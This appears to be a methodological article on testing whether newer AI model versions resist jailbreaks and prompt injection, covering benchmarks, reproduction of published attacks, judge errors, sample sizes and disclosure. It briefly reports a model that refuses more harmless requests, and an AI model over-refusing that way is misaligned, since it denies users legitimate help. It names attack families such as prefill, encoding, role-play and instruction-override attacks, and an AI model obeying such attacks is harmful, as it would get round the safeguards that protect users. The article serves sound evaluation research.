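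A new model version can become more resistant to some attacks and more vulnerable to others. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but is slightly more vulnerable to harmful system prompts and to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more harmless ones, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

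Some developers publish too little for outsiders to check a trend. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 for between 1 and 200 attempts, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 and Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A claim that attacks succeed half as often could describe a fall from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with their email.

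### When a test reaches its limits

A test stops being useful for measuring trends when nearly every model fails it or nearly every model passes. On the ART benchmark, attackers could already break most models in nearly every scenario with ten attempts, so the results showed little difference between those models.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The ART paper uses the same numbers of attempts, so the benchmark was probably ART or a version of it. Anthropic has also used ART in a system card, alongside separate tests in which attackers adapted to the model.

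The 2.0% for Opus 5 comes from the newer benchmark and the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 does not, so much of the apparent improvement in Anthropic's models, by a factor of about 17, could come from the change of test. Opus 4.5 also had a much lower rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which tested indirect prompt injection too. Only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded there.

Other tests have become too easy for the models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Opus 5 as a browser agent. If those scenarios were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%. If a successor resisted these attacks better than Opus 5, the test could not show the improvement.

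Developers tend to keep a test while scores are improving and replace it with a harder one once the newest model's attack success rate reaches zero. They have good reason to switch, but doing so can make the record misleading. Each retired test shows a downward trend, and the higher success rates on its replacement look like the start of a new series, even though they come from the same models or their close successors.

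### The claims against four checks

The table shows whether each of the main claims meets the conditions for a valid comparison of versions. A "no" isn't always a fault. For instance, the UK institute was testing whole systems, so the safeguards were part of what it wanted to compare.

| Claim | Same attacks? | Same judge? | Same effort? | Same system configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: expert time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours | No, a public attack and then a new one | Unclear | No, effort is the result | No, each system had its own safeguards |
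| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: prompt injection success fell between models of May 2024 and August 2025 | Probably | Probably | Yes, 10 attempts | Unclear |
| Dziemian and colleagues: 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, but some came from the older model | Yes | Yes, one rerun of each attack | Unclear |
| Anthropic, in Schneier on Security: 5.5% on Opus 4.8, 2.0% on Opus 5 | Same benchmark, but possibly different rounds | Probably | Yes, 15 attempts | Unclear |
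| Google, in VentureBeat: relative improvements for Gemini 3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

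## Designing a retrospective test and reporting its limits

Many of the trend claims above are hard to check because they rely on tests that nobody designed to compare versions. A tester who plans the comparison in advance can avoid most of these problems by working through seven steps:

1. State the claim that the test will check.
2. Choose old attacks by a rule that ignores their best reported results.
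3. Reproduce each attack on its original version, or on the nearest version still available.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same days and score them with the same judge.
5. Search for fresh attacks on both versions with the same budget.
6. Use harmless tasks to check that both versions can follow the attacks.
7. Store the raw responses so that someone can rescore them later.

### Choosing the claim and the attacks

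The claim determines how many of these steps a tester needs. Someone who only wants to know whether an old prompt still works on one system can leave out the fresh attacks, but they are needed to show that the new version is harder to attack. A useful claim specifies the versions, the kind of harm, the number of attempts and the smallest difference that would matter. An example is "With ten attempts per goal, attackers get malware from version B at least 10 percentage points less often than from version A." Writing the claim down before testing makes it harder to draw a broad conclusion from a narrow test.

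The rule for choosing attacks might be to take every attack published in 2024 with public code, or a random sample of those. Taking the attacks with the highest published success rates would introduce the selection effect described earlier.

The choice of attacks can decide the result. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same harmful requests and the same judge. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. TAP and DeepInception, both from late 2023, never worked, so a tester who used only those two would have thought GPT-5.1 immune. The attacks' age would not be enough to explain their failure, because AIR, an attack from October 2024, still succeeded 78% of the time on GPT-5.1, which came out about a year later.

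Testers can reduce this risk by sorting attacks by how they work and including some of each kind. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for a benchmark from MLCommons, an association that develops tests for AI systems. The scheme's four families cover attacks that reword a request, encode it, present it openly inside a role-play or an order to ignore the rules, or build it up from parts. Each attack belongs to exactly one category. Without such a scheme, widely publicised jailbreaks tend to dominate a test, and testers may be unable to tell an improvement in the models from a change in the mix of attacks.

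### Reproducing the old result

An attack's published success rate is a poor baseline for comparing model versions, because a new tester's code, judge and settings will all differ slightly from the original ones. Suppose a paper reported 70% and the tester's copy of the attack gets 50% on the same snapshot. The 20-point gap comes from differences in the test, so only a drop from 50% can count as a change between versions. The reproduction also serves as a positive control.

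Fang and colleagues did this for all 30 of their attacks, using AI agents to write the code. One agent turned each paper into a plan, a second wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan line by line. The agents could also read the original code for 22 attacks but had only the paper for the other eight. Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack in the setting of its own paper, matching the dataset, the target model and, where they could, the judge.

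The reproduced rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points. Some were higher and others lower, so the differences partly cancelled out, and the reproduced rates were 0.26 points higher on average. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of their published rates, and six differed by more than 10.

| Attack | Target | Published rate | Reproduced rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
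| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Suppose a tester runs the rebuilt SATA-MLM on a newer model and gets 68%. That is the same as the published rate, but 20 points lower than the rebuilt attack's own rate on GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the rebuilt attack's higher success rate to better retries, so their copy is a somewhat stronger attack than the original.

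The average was also close partly because of how Fang and colleagues corrected errors. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the rate in its paper, another agent looked for faults and repaired the code, and they kept the repair if the rate rose. They didn't do the same for attacks that scored too high. In the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the repairs cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the 30 rebuilt attacks would have scored on average between one and two points below the published rates. This is a reasonable way to find bugs, but it would be risky in a retrospective test. If an attack scores low because the provider has changed the target, adjusting the code until the rate recovers would hide the change the tester is looking for.

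Attacks rebuilt without their original code can be much less successful. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, GTA, the code raised the rate by 48.6 points. Someone who rebuilt GTA from its paper and ran it only on a new model could mistake the effect of missing details for an improvement in the model.

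Some differences from the original tests remain. GPT-4o replaced the human judges used in three papers, and the main text names the target models without snapshot dates. A reproduced rate can therefore match the published one because the effects of changes in the target, judge and code cancel out.

If the provider has retired the original version, the tester has to use a substitute, such as a later snapshot from the same product line or an open-weight model that the original paper also attacked. Neighbouring snapshots can differ a lot, as those of GPT-3.5 did, so a substitute gives only a rough baseline.

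### Running the versions side by side

A hosted system and the load on its servers can change from day to day. The tester should therefore alternate between versions, for example by sending each goal to both within a few minutes, so that these changes affect both about equally. People who label responses shouldn't know which version produced them, and they need to label a sample from each version because the judge's error rates may differ between versions.

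Two searches for fresh attacks have equal budgets only if they use the same attacking model, the same judge to guide them, and the same number of queries and runs. The tester should also develop the attacks on some goals and measure success on others, as CAISI did in its study of agent hijacking. Otherwise the success rate will include successes from prompts that happen to fit the goals used in the search.

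The invented results below come from a test that follows all these steps.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack, as published | 70% | – |
| Old attack, reproduced | 50% | 15% |
| Fresh attacks, equal budget | 60% | 45% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 80% | 90% |

Comparing the published 70% with the new version's 15% gives a fall of 55 points, but 20 of those disappear when the tester reproduces the attack on the old version. The old attack's success rate has therefore fallen by 35 points, while the rate for fresh attacks has fallen by only 15, so much of the old attack's decline probably comes from a poor fit with the new version or from a block on that particular attack. The new version completes more of the harmless tasks, so inability is unlikely to explain the 15-point fall for fresh attacks. If the sample is large enough, the tester can say that the old attack works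 much less often and that the new version is moderately harder to attack with this search method.

The stored record should include refusals, empty replies and error messages, with the time of each call.

### How many trials are enough

People often try an old jailbreak a handful of times, get only refusals and conclude that it no longer works. If an attack has a true success rate *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5%:

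$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all failures | Upper limit for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

After five failures, the attack could still work about half the time. After 100, a success rate above 3.6% is unlikely. These limits come from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. A one-sided limit, like those given earlier for zero successes, puts the whole 5% at the upper end, giving lower values of 45% for five trials and 3.0% for 100. Researchers should report which kind they use.

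Small samples are even less useful for comparing versions. Suppose an attack works in three of five attempts on the old version and none of five on the new one. Even if both versions were equally vulnerable, three successes in ten attempts would all fall on the same version about 17% of the time.

Measuring an improvement also takes more trials as success rates fall. The table shows how many goals per version a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the success rate has halved, at the usual 5% significance level.

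| Old version | New version | Goals needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 |

Commonly used safety datasets have 100 to 500 prompts, which is too few for the last of these comparisons. Sending the same goals to both versions and comparing the results goal by goal can somewhat reduce the number of prompts needed, because some goals are easy or hard on both versions.

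Repeating each goal many times is a poor substitute for having more goals. If the results of repeated attempts on one goal have a correlation of ρ, then *N* attempts, *m* on each goal, are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten attempts on each of ten goals and a ρ of 0.5, the 100 attempts are worth about 18. A hundred failures would then leave an upper limit of roughly 18%, not 3.6%. Repeats are still useful for finding out how often an attack works on a particular goal, but they say little about goals that the tester didn't include.

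### Three editions of one benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark is an attempt to measure vulnerability regularly, and its editions already differ too much to show a trend. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 and its main measure, the Resilience Gap. The test sends a system a set of plain harmful prompts, then sends the same prompts disguised by known jailbreak methods, and uses the same judge for both. The gap is

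$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where NVR, the non-violating rate, is the share of responses that do not break MLCommons's safety standard. A system that responds acceptably to 90% of plain prompts and 70% of disguised ones has a gap of 20 points. The plain prompts show how much of the unsafe behaviour was there without an attack.

Version 0.7 was a method paper without test results that contributed the scheme for classifying attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) combined that scheme with the paired design and added written procedures for choosing systems and prompts. It also changed the judge, which now scores separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives real help. A fixed rule turns the two scores into a verdict.

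| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Plain harmful prompts | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Average Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap in version 1.0 is not direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The choice of systems alone had a large effect. The three smaller models in version 1.0, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the result from version 0.5, so the five larger ones must have averaged about -0.5 points. MLCommons had selected ten systems, but two dropped out when the company hosting them changed its service. If the panel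 had included two more small models with the same average gap, the overall average would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57.

Three of the larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain prompts. In version 0.5, MLCommons had found no system that scored better for jailbreak resistance than for ordinary safety. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain the change. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread the disguised answers. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish between the first two explanations.

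The Resilience Gap can also mislead readers unless they see the unsafe rates both with and without an attack. In version 1.0, violent crime and self-harm had almost the same unsafe rate under attack, at 16.7% and 16.1%. But their gaps were 15.1 and 2.0 points, because systems rarely gave unsafe responses to plain prompts about violent crime and often did to those about self-harm. A new model version that became worse at refusing plain requests, but had the same unsafe rate under attack, would therefore have a smaller gap and appear more resilient.

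The baseline for violent crime is also fragile. Eight systems each answered 24 prompts, giving 192 responses. The reported unsafe rate of 1.56% corresponds to three of them, so a single error by the judge would have changed the rate by a third.

The judge's published error rates can't be used to correct these results. On a sample of 859 responses with human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe, about twice the overall unsafe rate measured under attack (18.65%). Like Shen and colleagues' judge, it must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the actual test, perhaps because the benchmark contained more clear refusals. Only the first 40 labelled responses had nine reviewers, and a single person labelled the rest.

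The way MLCommons chose its attacks could also distort the results. It tried several settings for each attack on three models and kept those with the highest success rates. One of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the eight systems tested and had also helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's measured gap may therefore be too large.

A system's grade can also change between editions when its behaviour hasn't, because each edition compares the system's unsafe rate with that of a reference system. A rate between half and one and a half times the reference rate is graded "Good". If a system's unsafe rate stayed at 20% while the reference rate dropped from 20% to 10%, its grade would fall from "Good" to "Fair".

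MLCommons could connect the two editions by running both complete tests on a few of the same systems, which is possible because the systems in both editions have open weights. If the gap for those systems were 8 points smaller on version 1.0 than on version 0.5, most of the decline in the average would come from the new test. Outsiders can't do this because MLCommons didn't name the systems in version 0.5 and keeps the attacks in version 1.0 secret so that developers can't train on them.

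### What to disclose

A reader who wants to check a retrospective test, or use it as the baseline for a later one, needs at least the following:

- **Version identifier:** the exact name sent to the API, and whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For open weights, the name should point to one particular file.
- **Test dates:** the first and last day of testing for each version, since filters can change under a fixed name.
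- **Configuration:** the system prompt, sampling settings, tools and known filters, along with the number of attempts per goal.
- **Origin and date of each attack:** who found it, when it first appeared and which model its author developed it on.
- **Original and reproduced rates:** both figures, with the number of goals behind each and any changes to the attack's code.
- **Judge and its error rates:** the judge's own version and instructions, with its false positive and true positive rates on each tested version.
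- **Versions no longer available:** which ones the tester couldn't run, and what replaced them.

A limitations paragraph is more useful when it gives details of the particular test. For example, a tester could report running 200 goals on a named snapshot from 3 to 5 March, using an attack developed in 2024 on a version that no longer exists. The tester could add that the attack succeeded 70% of the time in the original paper but 50% on the oldest snapshot still available. Readers could then see that part of any decline from the original 70% comes from the change of test or snapshot. Papers often give only a general warning, sometimes under a heading such as "Temporal Validity", that providers update their models and the results may not hold for later versions. This is true of any study of a hosted model, so it doesn't help readers interpret the numbers in a particular one.

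Maple and colleagues report that, for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, they could not always reproduce published attack success rates. They suggest several reasons, including different definitions of success, newer models and attacks that transfer poorly. But because the attacks are secret, readers can't see which rates MLCommons failed to reproduce or how large the differences were.

Full disclosure doesn't require publishing working prompts. MLCommons publishes combined results and keeps its prompts, responses and scoring records for authorised auditors. Goel and colleagues recommend a log of every prompt, response, time, model version and attack setting, with a hash for each entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A tester could publish the hashes immediately and show the prompts to an auditor years later, who could confirm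 that the original test used those prompts.

### Open or closed targets

Researchers disagree about which models to test. Those who favour open-weight models point out that anyone can rerun the test on the same weights. MLCommons also chose open models because running them let it control who kept copies of its secret prompts, and because the terms of service of closed systems may forbid attack tests. It plans to add closed systems in later editions.

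Other researchers answer that most people use closed systems, so a test that leaves them out misses much of the risk. Those systems include filters and other safeguards, and Maple and colleagues expect a model with such safeguards to resist attacks better than the same model alone.

Fang and colleagues' results show that an open model can be a poor substitute for a closed one, even when both come from the same developer. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, complied with 9.1% of attacks on average, compared with 29.5% for its closed model, GPT-5.1. Attacks that present a request as code, a database query or another structured document worked 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 65.2% on GPT-5.1. A tester who used the open model to represent OpenAI's products would have dismissed the kind of attack that worked best against GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial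 assistants to handle structured requests well, which may make them more vulnerable to these attacks.

Tests of open-weight models can also be hard to repeat. MLCommons used a hosting company to access its models, which is how it lost two of the ten. The Qwen model it tested was a quantised copy, so someone who ran the original weights might get a different result. Keeping a local copy avoids both problems, but the largest open models need expensive hardware.

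*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions and estimates what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Because these models matter most to attackers today, the results are more useful for assessing current risks than a test of small open models. But the scores will become hard to compare with later ones once providers retire the models.

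The choice between open and closed models depends on the claim. To say that a commercial product has become harder to attack, a tester has to attack that product. To find out why attacks become less effective, or to follow vulnerability over many years, open models are better because the tester can hold everything else constant. A single test can include both. Four of the ten models in Fang and colleagues' test were open. The open models also provide a check on the method. If a later tester reruns the attacks on the same weights and gets the same success rates, the code and the judge probably haven't changed much, and a different rate on a closed system is more likely to reflect a change in that system.
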